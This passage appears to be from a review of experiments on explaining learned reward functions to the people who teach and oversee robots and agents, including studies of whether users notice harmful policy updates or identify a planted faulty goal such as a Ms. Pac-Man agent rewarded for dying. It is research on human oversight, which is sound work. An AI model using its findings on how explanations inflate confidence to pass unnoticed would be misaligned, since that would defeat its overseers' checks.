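All the scouts used the full rule, so the experiment can't show whether the teaching assumption helped them. Two other studies tested the assumption with people, and their results conflict.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who only wants to get somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement if both are allowed, so seeing them on the pavement should raise the probability that the grass is forbidden from 50% to 67%. A person who was teaching the robot would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show that it was. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was just walking.

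They prove that in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't. The proof first shows that a robot that reads actions literally does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher adapts to it. It then shows that with someone who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, because the literal robot's assumption is correct.

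Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had crossed a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Some knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's score would add to their pay. Even with these people, the literal robot identified the dangerous tiles slightly more accurately than the robot that assumed people were teaching, though the difference could be due to chance. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach. Letting the robot estimate how much each person taught made no difference.

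There is better evidence for the method the scouts' rule is based on. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that a learner that assumes its examples were chosen to teach it gains at least as much from an example as one that doesn't, under two conditions. The teacher has to pick the example the learner would rank as most helpful, and that example has to point closer to the truth than the runner-up. In a small study, volunteers taught a program which squares on a five-by-five map were good or bad by choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. On all five maps, the program learned more when it assumed it was being taught. When another program picked the arrows at random, the assumption didn't help, probably because the learner read too much into them.

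The two studies may conflict because the volunteers with the arrows could see the learner's current estimate before each choice, while the people crossing the grid were teaching someone whose beliefs they couldn't see. If so, the teaching assumption fits users better when they have seen an explanation, but the scouts made the same assumption about users who had seen one and users who hadn't.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), an earlier paper that formally models a human who teaches and a robot that expects to be taught, notes that there may be several consistent ways to teach and to interpret the teaching. So even when the user does teach, the user and the robot could each follow a sensible but different way and misunderstand each other.

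### How the scouts explained themselves

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. The proposal-only group saw each route on the map with a sentence containing only the scout's proposal to take it. For the brief-explanation group, the sentence also included the main benefit, for instance that the route was among the top 1% of those sampled for saving time. The full-explanation group saw all of this and a separate panel with the drawbacks, such as less exploration and less gold, and the changes in the scouts' weights.

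The scouts' planner supplied the content of each explanation, and a program chose its form from a set of sentence templates. The templates differed, for example, in whether they compared the route with an alternative. After each round, commanders rated how satisfied they were with the latest proposals and explanations. The program used these ratings to estimate which forms the commander currently preferred. It did this with a hidden Markov model (a statistical method for tracking something that changes over time and can't be observed directly). The program also shortened messages it had already given. The researchers took the idea of shortening from chimpanzees, some of which invite others to play by raising an arm, a gesture that began as the start of a playful hit.

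The explanations therefore adapted to what commanders liked. An experiment by one of the researchers suggests that what people like can be far from what helps them understand. Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 202 people watch simulated robots demonstrate how far their arms could reach. People's ratings of how easy it was to tell where a robot could reach had a correlation of only 0.11 with their accuracy.

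### What the scouts and the commanders learned

The participants were psychology students. They first had to pass a test on the rules, and 167 did. The researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks during the game and 13 more as outliers, which left 135.

They measured learning with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two lists order each pair of goals. Four goals make six pairs. The correlation is 1 if the lists agree on all six pairs, 0 if they agree on three and −1 if they agree on none.

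| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |
| Correlation between the scouts' weights and the true ones | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent share of pairs in the right order | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Did commanders get better at reading the scouts' weights? | No (p = 0.78) | Yes (p = 0.002) | Yes (p = 0.007) |

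The scouts learned something in every group, and they learned significantly more from commanders who saw explanations. This is direct evidence that explaining a learned reward can improve the feedback the system gets. But the improvement is modest. Going from 60% to 75% means getting about one more pair right out of six, and random guessing would get three right. The measure also ignores the size of the weights, so the scouts' score would not have dropped if they had raised a dominant goal's weight from 60% to 90%.

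The scouts' estimates stopped improving after four rounds, about a quarter of the game. By then the scouts had received 12 answers, in principle more than enough to identify one of the 24 possible orders of four goals. Their choice of proposals may partly explain the plateau. Once the weights settle, the best-looking routes are probably similar to one another, so answers about them add little information.

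To measure understanding, the researchers asked commanders every two rounds to set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. Commanders who saw no explanations were no more accurate at the end than at the beginning, although they had watched about 45 proposals. Those who saw full explanations did best, and were ahead of the brief-explanation group from the middle of the game onwards, with p-values between 0.019 and 0.031. Part of this lead may reflect reading comprehension, since the full explanations described how the weights had changed.

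The researchers chose the 13 outliers, seven of them from the full-explanation group, by their alignment scores, the outcome under study. Leaving out extreme scores makes each group look more uniform, so the differences between groups can seem more certain than they are. Others should be able to check how much the exclusions matter using the study's public dataset (2022), though the largest differences, with p-values below 0.001, would probably remain with the outliers included.

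Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Commanders rated how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts were to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so commanders had little reason to distrust them. But commanders in the proposal-only group apparently trusted their scouts about as much as other commanders did, even though those scouts understood them much less well.

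### Why understanding more did not mean teaching better

Commanders given full explanations understood the scouts better than those given brief ones, but the scouts didn't learn significantly more from them. Yuan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but didn't test either.

One possible explanation is that commanders may have been too busy following three scouts and a changing map to use the extra detail when deciding what to accept. The full-explanation group did take longer, at about two minutes per round compared with 1.4 for the brief-explanation group. But they also set the sliders more accurately, which shows that they absorbed the detail. If they were overloaded, the difficulty must have been in applying what they knew, and the study has no measure of workload that could show this.

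The other reason is that accepting and rejecting are very crude ways to teach. Each round has only eight possible combinations, so a commander may find the best one without knowing much about the scouts' weights, and can't use any further knowledge to teach them. Someone who realises that the scouts give bombs 20 percentage points too little weight can't tell them so. Commanders used the sliders to report what they thought the scouts believed, but the scouts never saw the settings. If the sliders had set the scouts' own weights, a commander could have finished teaching in one move.

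This second account seems more likely, and the timing of the results supports it. Brief explanations improved the scouts' learning within the first quarter of the game, but commanders who saw them didn't become significantly better than the proposal-only group at reading the scouts' weights until the very end. So better knowledge of the weights probably didn't cause the early improvement. A simpler explanation is that commanders learned from the brief sentence what each route was good for, which they needed to know to judge it, while the proposal-only group had to work this out from the map. If so, the experiment is better evidence for describing proposals clearly than for displaying the learned reward.

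A good test would be to let commanders say which weight was wrong. If full explanations then did better, crude feedback was the problem. If they did better only on a simpler map, the problem was overload. Full explanations may also already help a little, since 0.5 is higher than 0.4 and a small difference is easy to miss with groups of 45.

Gao's experiment on robot arms showed a similar gap between how well people understood the robot and how well they worked with it. One group saw demonstrations chosen to correct a viewer's likely beliefs, and judged the arm's reach 32% more accurately than a group that saw the arm sweep through its range. But the two groups did about equally well when they then worked with the robot to clear a table.

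The gap also appears in later work with simulated users. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual assumption that the human knows exactly what the robot believes. The simulated human has to infer the robot's beliefs from what the robot does, and then chooses actions partly to influence those beliefs. The robot learned more about the human's preferences with this method than with three others.

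Li and colleagues also varied how reliably the simulated human picked the best action. With a rationality parameter of 0.5, the human acted so randomly that neither side learned what the other believed. At 1, 5 and 10, the human eventually read the robot's belief correctly, and did so sooner at higher values. But the robot became surer of the human's true preferences at 5 than at 10. They infer that a highly rational human is less inclined to take the actions that teach most. Because both players were programs, the result shows only that knowing a learner's belief doesn't guarantee good teaching.

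### What the game made easy

As in the experiments on choosing between clips, the commanders didn't have to work out what they wanted. The game gave them their weights and kept them on the screen throughout. The commanders also had only the four goals that the scouts' model included, so no feature was missing from it.

The explanations were also accurate, because they came straight from the weights and features that the scouts used to plan. A reward learned with a neural network would have to be interpreted before it could be explained. The commanders had no reason to mislead the scouts, and only the length of the game might have made them lose patience.

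Yuan and colleagues left the effect of better alignment on the scouts' performance for later work, so it is unclear how much one more correct pair of goals helped the scouts perform on the map. They also didn't plant a fault in the scouts' weights to see whether commanders would notice it, or ask commanders whether they would let the scouts carry on alone. The slider settings offer partial evidence on whether commanders would notice a fault, because they could show whether commanders realised that the scouts' weights differed from the ones on their own screens. But a commander who set the sliders correctly only reported a difference, and could object to it only by rejecting the next route.

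## Experiments on whether explanations improve the user's teaching

An explanation is easier to act on if it shows what the system is uncertain about and includes a request for feedback on that, unlike the scouts' explanations. Several experiments have tested whether people who get such an explanation teach the system a better reward function.

### When the user's attention is uneven

Merker and colleagues model uneven attention with a separate rationality parameter βᵢ for each feature, which is close to zero if the user isn't attending to it:

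P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

In the coffee task, suppose the user's true weights are B = (0.5, 0.5), and the robot considers A = (1, 0) and B equally likely. It asks the user to choose between X, the upright route close to the laptop, and Y, the more tilted one well clear of it. For this one answer, the user watches the cup and forgets about the laptop. They then pick X with a probability of 0.62, instead of the 0.27 it would be if they were paying attention to both. What the robot learns from this depends on what it assumes about their attention:

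| The robot assumes that the user attended to | Chance of picking X under A | Under B | Probability of A after the user picks X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features (β = 5 and 5) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Uprightness only (β = 5 and 0) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

After one careless answer, the first robot infers that the laptop probably doesn't matter, while the second robot's estimate hardly changes. But a robot can't see what the user is thinking about, so it has to infer this from their behaviour or try to influence it.

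### Finding the neglected feature

In their May 2026 study, Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across the user's demonstrations. A user who is attending to the laptop will pass it at about the same distance every time, while the distance will vary widely if they aren't. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate users who care about each possible combination of features. This shows how much each feature typically varies over ten demonstrations when a user is attending to it and when they aren't.

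The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features. Suppose the spread in laptop distance is four times as likely if the user was neglecting that feature, and the spread in uprightness is ten times as likely if the user was attending to that one. If all sets were equally likely to begin with, the user is now four times as likely to have neglected only laptop distance as to have neglected neither feature, ten times as likely as to have neglected both, and forty times as likely as to have neglected only uprightness.

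A wide spread doesn't show whether the user forgot the feature or doesn't care about it. The researchers therefore use a language model, GPT-5.2, to pick the features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and the robot ignores the others, such as distance to the apple. The language model's predictions about a typical person thus partly determine what the robot asks about. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask the user whether the feature matters. The method could also miss a neglected feature that happens to vary little. For example, if the laptop is always at the far end of the desk, every carry may pass it at about the same distance, whether or not the user is thinking about it.

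Once the robot has picked a feature, it says that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then looks for the one set of weights that best explains the old and new demonstrations together. For the old ones, it assumes that β is low for the laptop and high for everything else, and for the new ones it assumes the reverse.

### What twelve people taught a robot arm

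Merker and colleagues tested this with twelve people, who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Everyone taught the robot in three conditions, in varying order. In each condition, they gave three demonstrations for a robot that had been poorly taught about distance to a person, and three for one poorly taught about distance to a laptop. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the trajectories the robot would choose, as a fraction of the full range of rewards among the test trajectories.

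| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Only asked for them | −0.018 |
| Carried out the movement it currently thought best (a rollout) | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than the other two (p < 0.001), though the gain was only about 2% of the range. In the other two conditions, more teaching made the robot slightly worse.

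These figures reflect both the explanations and a reweighting of the demonstrations, which the robot did only in the explanation condition. Merker and colleagues reasoned that they had told people what to attend to only in that condition. To separate the two effects, they repeated the analysis without reweighting, and the demonstrations given after an explanation then changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When they instead reweighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the gap narrowed greatly. The remaining differences still favoured explanations but were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

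So the explanation improved the learned reward mainly by letting the robot interpret the demonstrations differently. It's unclear how much of that required an explanation. A robot that has found a neglected feature can discount what the old demonstrations suggest about it without telling the user. Only the assumption that people were concentrating on the named feature in the new demonstrations depends on the user having heard and followed the request. The researchers didn't test these two changes separately.

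People followed the request, and nearly all reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified what the robot had got wrong. When the robot asked about distance to the person, their distances from the laptop varied about three times as much as in the other conditions, which suggests that they had stopped worrying about the laptop. The reweighting assumes this behaviour, which also helps to explain why the same demonstrations were unhelpful when the robot treated every feature in them as informative.

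But the average distance from the named object hardly changed. In the laptop task, it was 0.380 after an explanation, 0.378 with no guidance and 0.360 after a rollout. Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the sentence in two opposite ways. Some thought they should show the robot a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop than before, while others kept as far away as they could. The sentence named the feature to demonstrate but didn't describe what the robot had got wrong about it. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

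Explanations didn't significantly reduce workload, which averaged 25.6 out of 100 with them, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred rollouts said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from nothing.

### When showing behaviour helps

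The rollouts in that study did not help, but other researchers have had better results. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) had 26 people teach a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. Participants gave five demonstrations per round, for up to ten rounds. After each round, one group watched five examples of what the robot would now do from different starting points. These examples had the same proportion of successes and failures as the robot's overall behaviour. The other group saw examples only at the end.

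Everyone in the first group taught their robot to reach a goal from every square, but four people in the other group never managed this. The first group also needed fewer demonstrations and predicted the robot's behavior better, getting 4.0 out of 5 next moves right compared with 3.3, and 4.8 out of 5 destinations compared with 3.9. They didn't report understanding the robot any better, or finding the task more or less demanding.

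The examples probably helped because a failure on a grid shows directly what to teach next. If the robot gets stuck on the left, it needs a demonstration from the left. One person who saw no examples gave up after noticing that the displayed success rate wasn't changing. A rollout of a robot arm with a mug is harder to diagnose, since the viewer has to judge four features at once and work out which is wrong. Participants in the arm study also saw only one rollout before each set of demonstrations.

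Once a user had demonstrated both goals, Gu and colleagues counted the robot as successful if it reached either one. They told users to prefer one goal when it was close enough, but a robot could score 100% without learning this preference. The result is therefore stronger evidence that examples help people teach a robot to complete a task than that examples help people teach it their preferences.

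*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) found that replaying the situations the teacher had already demonstrated wasn't enough guidance. Feedback helped when it showed how well the robot handled other situations. This makes sense because a robot will usually do well in the situations it was taught, and the teacher needs to see where it does poorly.

### Asking about the neglected feature

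Asking users to demonstrate a feature again makes them repeat something they have already had trouble with. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two clips. The robot uses its list of neglected features to set its starting probabilities (an "informed prior") and to tell the user what to look at.

Suppose the robot's estimates after the demonstrations are those in the middle column, where ± marks one standard deviation:

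| Feature | Weight estimated from demonstrations | Weight in the informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Uprightness, taught well | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from the laptop, neglected | 0.05 ± 0.1 | Any value equally likely |
| Distance from the apple, irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

The less certain the language model is that a feature is irrelevant, the more room the robot leaves for it to matter.

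Forgetting the laptop estimate saves a lot of questions. After the demonstrations, the robot assigns a laptop weight of 0.5 a probability about 25,000 times lower than a weight of 0.05. If the user's true weight is 0.5, each choice of Y over X improves the odds of 0.5 against 0.05 by a factor of about 1.9, so it would take about 15 such answers to make the two values equally likely. With the informed prior, they are equally likely from the start. Forgetting also makes the laptop's weight the most uncertain one, so choosing questions by information gain leads the robot to ask about the laptop.

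The twelve participants answered questions under four conditions: the informed prior alone, the message about the neglected feature alone, both, and neither. One task was about the laptop and the other was about a person beside the table. A simulated user had supplied the original, flawed demonstrations, so every participant started with the same robot.

| Starting probabilities | Message | Improvement in reward over neither change (effect size) | Workload out of 100 |
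|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | – | 24.7 |
| Informed | No | 1.36 | 25.1 |
| Standard | Yes | 1.55 | 17.6 |
| Informed | Yes | 5.84 | 17.2 |

The effect size is the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied between people. A value of 5.84 therefore means the improvement was very consistent, not necessarily very large. Both changes had significant effects (p < 0.001 for each), and together they improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). They probably reinforce each other because the informed prior makes the robot ask about the laptop, and the message makes the user look at the laptop when answering.

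Messages also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026), and reduced workload (p = 0.002). The earlier study found no reduction in workload, perhaps because guiding an arm by hand takes the same physical effort whatever the person is thinking about. But people didn't significantly prefer the conditions with messages when they ranked all four (p = 0.231).

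This is the best evidence so far that telling people what a robot is unsure about improves the reward it learns. But as in the May study, the robot that gave the message also ignored every other feature when choosing questions and interpreting answers. The October study did not test the message without these changes. In the May study, most of the benefit came from the change in how the robot interpreted answers, and the same may be true here.

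### The cost of narrowing attention

A user who looks only at the laptop can't tell the robot how much the laptop matters compared with everything else. Suppose two users both give the laptop a weight of 0.2, but one gives uprightness 0.3 and the other gives it 0.8. The first prefers route Y and the second route X. If the robot asks them to consider only the laptop, each will pick Y 65% of the time, and no number of these answers will reveal that they want different routes.

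Merker and colleagues saw the effect of this in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, robots that gave messages improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, so as the answers push up the laptop's weight, the other weights have to shrink. If the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, for example, the weight on uprightness can't be more than 0.44, even if it was correctly 0.8 before. The user isn't considering uprightness, so none of their answers can correct this. When the demonstrations had neglected two features, the decline didn't appear, and robots with messages did about as well as robots without them.

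With standard starting probabilities, the simulated robots eventually did worse with messages than without them, although people in the study taught the robot better with messages. A likely reason for the difference is that simulated users without messages weighed every feature with equal care, which real people find hard. The study also stopped after ten questions, and the harm from narrow attention builds up over time.

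Some participants noticed the problem themselves. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features. Merker and colleagues propose directing the user's attention to more features once the robot has learned enough about the neglected one, but they don't yet know when to do this or whether changing the instructions midway would confuse people.

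### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A robot can also explain itself through its choice of questions, without a separate message. Habibian and colleagues, whose survey found that people read a robot's questions as signs of what it has learned, built a way of choosing questions on this idea. They describe what the robot has learned with a list z, which contains the average of each feature in the behaviour it would now choose, and the standard deviation, which shows how unsure it is. The probability that a person expects question Q from a robot that has learned z is

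P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and standard deviations of the features in the options on show.

Suppose the coffee robot has learned to keep the cup's uprightness at 0.9 but is unsure about its distance from the laptop, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the robot shows two upright carries with laptop distances of 0.2 and 0.8, the question matches z exactly. If it tilts the cup to an uprightness of 0.3 in one of the carries, the average uprightness falls to 0.6 and its standard deviation rises to 0.3. The exponential then drops from 1 to 0.84, and three such questions lower it to 0.58, so the person becomes less likely to believe that the robot has learned about uprightness.

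The robot picks the question with the highest value of

information gained from the answer + λ × the person's probability for the true z

where λ sets how much it matters to keep the person informed. As the robot learns more, answers have less to tell it, so it gradually shifts towards questions that show what it knows. In simulation, robots that considered only the second term learned no faster than robots asking random questions. Robots that used both terms learned as fast as those that asked only for information.

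Habibian and colleagues then ran two studies, each with ten people and a real robot arm. In the first, people answered eight questions for each of three tasks. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen only for information, but didn't think the robot had learned their preferences any better (p = 0.233).

The second study tested whether people could use that understanding. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve combined questions, people correctly identified the cup as the one thing the robot hadn't learned. After twelve questions chosen only for information, they weren't sure about anything, including the two preferences it had learned. In a dish-stacking task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four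 questions. People stopped after about six combined questions, but when the questions were chosen only for information, they answered all twelve and still didn't trust the robot to work alone.

So explanations can save teaching effort even when they don't improve what the system learns from each answer. Merker and colleagues couldn't have detected this in their studies, because they fixed the number of demonstrations and questions in advance.

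Some of Habibian and colleagues' participants didn't know how to answer when one option got the height right and the other got the stacking right. The researchers had expected them to choose according to which mattered more. They now suspect that a question can vary several features when its purpose is to show what the robot knows, but should vary only one when its purpose is to learn. However, narrowing the user's attention in this way has a drawback, since a robot that never makes the user choose between height and stacking can't easily learn which matters more.

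### When the explanation is wrong or misread

In both studies by Merker and colleagues, the explanation always named the right feature. The researchers also told participants the robot's four objectives and repeated them before each condition, so participants already knew that the robot should keep away from the laptop. These studies show how a correct reminder affects people who know what they want, which is a much easier case than that of a user at home with an unreliable robot.

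If the May robot asked about uprightness when the user had neglected the laptop, it would discount its good evidence about the cup and rely on its poor evidence about the laptop. It would then interpret the new demonstrations as if the user had been thinking only about the cup. If the user ignored the message and tilted the cup to get around the laptop, the robot would take this as evidence that the user did not mind the tilt. The October simulations show part of this problem. When the robot misidentified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded the weight it had learned and performed worse until it relearned the weight from the user's answers.

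An explanation can also influence the user's judgement. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), 36 people taught a model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Some saw only the person's details, some also saw the model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a chart of the features behind it. The explanations made no significant difference to the model's final accuracy. Compared with predictions alone, they helped people who had done well in a practice round give better answers, but people who had done badly gave worse answers and were more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong (p = 0.05).

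These groups had only twelve people each, and the task had right answers, unlike a preference. But a user who has never thought about how close to the laptop is too close may be just as easy to influence. If the robot says it is unsure about the apple, the user might start keeping the cup away from apples.

A robot that mentions only its doubts also doesn't reveal its confident mistakes. If it is wrongly sure that the laptop doesn't matter, it won't mention the laptop, and Habibian and colleagues' method will choose questions that suggest it has finished learning. In their sorting task, the robot was still unsure about the cup, so its questions could show that doubt. They didn't test a robot that was confidently wrong.

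Showing the robot's best guess, however sure the robot is, can expose such mistakes. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had 87 people teach a virtual character to sort objects into bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Before each example, the character moved to the bin it expected. When the character started with a strong belief that everything goes in the nearest bin, this feedback improved its learning, because people saw the mistake and gave more examples from the outer ring. The feedback made no difference to its learning when it started with no particular belief.

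Users also have to understand the robot's feedback for it to help. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot that looked towards the bin it expected, only nine of 17 people realised what the look meant. The others thought it was watching them or nodding, and their teaching didn't improve.

In another version of the online test, the character had no feature for shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring. People who saw its guesses kept giving it examples of that rule, and it performed worse than when they taught it without feedback. But they also judged more accurately how badly it had learned the rule, which would matter more to someone deciding whether to let it sort their things.

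## Experiments on whether people notice a wrong reward

The people who taught a character with no feature for shape could tell it had learned badly but couldn't fix it. Noticing that a reward is wrong, finding what is wrong with it and correcting it are separate skills. A user might feel uneasy about the coffee robot without knowing why. Or they might work out that it gives too little weight to staying clear of the laptop, but then raise that weight so far that the robot spills the coffee.

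One view is that explanations expose errors, because a person who sees the reasons for a system's behaviour can object to the bad ones. REVEALE relies on this view when it assumes a reliable tester. The opposing view is that explanations mainly raise confidence, because a system that gives reasons seems competent whether or not the reasons are good. Explanations that expose errors should lead people to reject more bad systems and still accept the good ones, whereas explanations that mainly raise confidence should lead people to accept more of both.

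### Telling a bad update from a good one

The best evidence that people can notice a change for the worse comes from *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), which analysed data from 280 people who corrected an agent in a grid game. Participants knew that the agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The system then searched a small set of ready-made policies for the one that agreed with most of their corrections so far. Each policy had been trained on a different reward, such as one with only a weak penalty for lava, so an update in effect switched the agent to another reward.

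Some updates made the agent worse, and the researchers warned participants about this. Three of the four groups saw the old and new policies play side by side before deciding which to keep:

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed, with no choice |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board they had just corrected |
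| Random board | 76 | Both policies on a board picked at random |
| Contrasting board | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most |

When an update was harmful, people who saw the contrasting board rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board (p = 0.0002). The same-board group was better at judging which policy did better on that board, so carelessness does not explain the result. An update can fix the mistake that the user pointed out and cause new ones elsewhere. In the coffee task, a user who corrects the robot at a desk without a laptop, and then watches it again at that desk, will see a steadier cup but no sign that the weight on the laptop has fallen to zero.

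Being able to refuse updates also led to better agents. The contrasting-board group's final agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 for the group whose updates took effect automatically. Refusing an update is a crude way to correct a reward, but users can do it without knowing what went wrong.

The benefit will probably be smaller outside the experiment, for two reasons. The researchers treated the judgements as independent although each person made several, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. More importantly, the system found the contrasting board using the true scores, which a robot that is still learning doesn't have. If the robot's reward ignores the laptop, it will score two equally upright carries the same even if one passes close to the laptop and the other stays well clear of it, so it wouldn't select them to show the user. It could instead look for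 situations where the two policies behave most differently, but many of those differences might not matter to anyone.

### Identifying a planted goal

A more direct test is to plant a known fault in a reward and count how many people find it, but very few experiments have done this. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training agents on several rewards, including ones that no sensible person would choose, and asking people which goal an agent is pursuing.

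Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran such a test with 100 people and the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. One agent earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost 0.5 reward for every step it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision. Participants picked which of the four goals they thought the agent had and rated their confidence. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

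| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

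Only the video helped people identify all the goals better than chance. People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance, and those who were very confident after reading it were right only 21% of the time. The results for the sentence and the saliency map strongly support the view that explanations can raise confidence without exposing errors. However, every group in the study received an explanation, so we can't tell how confident or accurate people would have been without one.

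The results for the agent that tried to die are the most relevant to oversight. With the video, people identified this agent's goal correctly 45% of the time, and most of their wrong answers were that it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. With the reward forecast, people were correct about half the time, even though they did little better than chance on the other three goals. Only this agent had negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign alone. A simple display of the reward can therefore reveal a fault that is hard to see in behaviour, if the fault changes something as obvious as a sign.

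People who read the sentence seemed to assume that the agent had a sensible goal. They chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times, although each was the right answer 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was playing properly, but say this needs more research. If they are right, this is a problem for oversight, because users who expect a robot to have sensible goals will tend to interpret whatever it does as sensible.

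This test was also easier than a real check in one way, because the faulty goal was on the list of answers, whereas a user at home would have to think of it. There seem to be no published experiments that plant a fault in a reward learned from a user's own feedback and count how many users find it. The sorting task by Habibian and colleagues came close, but its robot was unsure about the cup rather than confidently wrong. A good experiment would also need to include correct rewards, because otherwise a user who rejected every reward would get a perfect score.

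### Finding the cause of a failure

People do better when they know that something has gone wrong and only have to find the cause. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 70 people watched a game character fail to make coffee properly. The researchers had trained the character in a kitchen that never changed, and then moved, blocked or removed one object. Participants chose which of four objects had changed and which of four descriptions fit the change, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

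Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the character at work. One group also saw, next to each snapshot, a picture of what the character would have needed to see to act correctly. To draw these pictures, the researchers trained a model to work backwards from a situation and an action to the situation before it. People with the pictures found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others (p < 0.00001). They were no slower and reported a lower workload.

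In the hardest case, the researchers removed an object that the recipe didn't need but that the character had come to depend on, much as a learned reward can depend on something that merely tends to accompany success. Only 3% of people found this cause without the pictures, and 27% found it with them. Most people missed it even with a good explanation and a list of possible answers.

These faults were in the kitchen, not in the reward. The researchers also chose one of the four snapshots because it showed the moment when the character went wrong, whereas a user looking for a fault in a reward has nobody to pick out such a moment.

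How people search for faults also matters. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made six altered versions of an agent that played a larger form of noughts and crosses. Ten people ranked the agents using explanations and a structured review, in which they answered what should have happened, what did happen and why. They ranked the agents well overall, but needed more precise explanations to separate those of similar quality. Dodge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who followed this kind of review found more faults, with fewer false alarms, than people who had the same explanations but no set procedure. This suggests giving the user of a home robot a short checklist along with the display.

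### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Instead of asking a person to read a reward, a program can check whether the reward agrees with the person's judgements about behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, do this with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). The person ranks some trajectories from best to worst, and the program ranks the same trajectories by their total reward. It then compares the two rankings pair by pair, using a version of the rank correlation from the scout game that allows for ties:

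TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

The researchers give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The list to rank also includes a risky style of driving that ends in a crash one time in ten:

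| Behaviour | Average reward | Place by reward | Place by a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky driving | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

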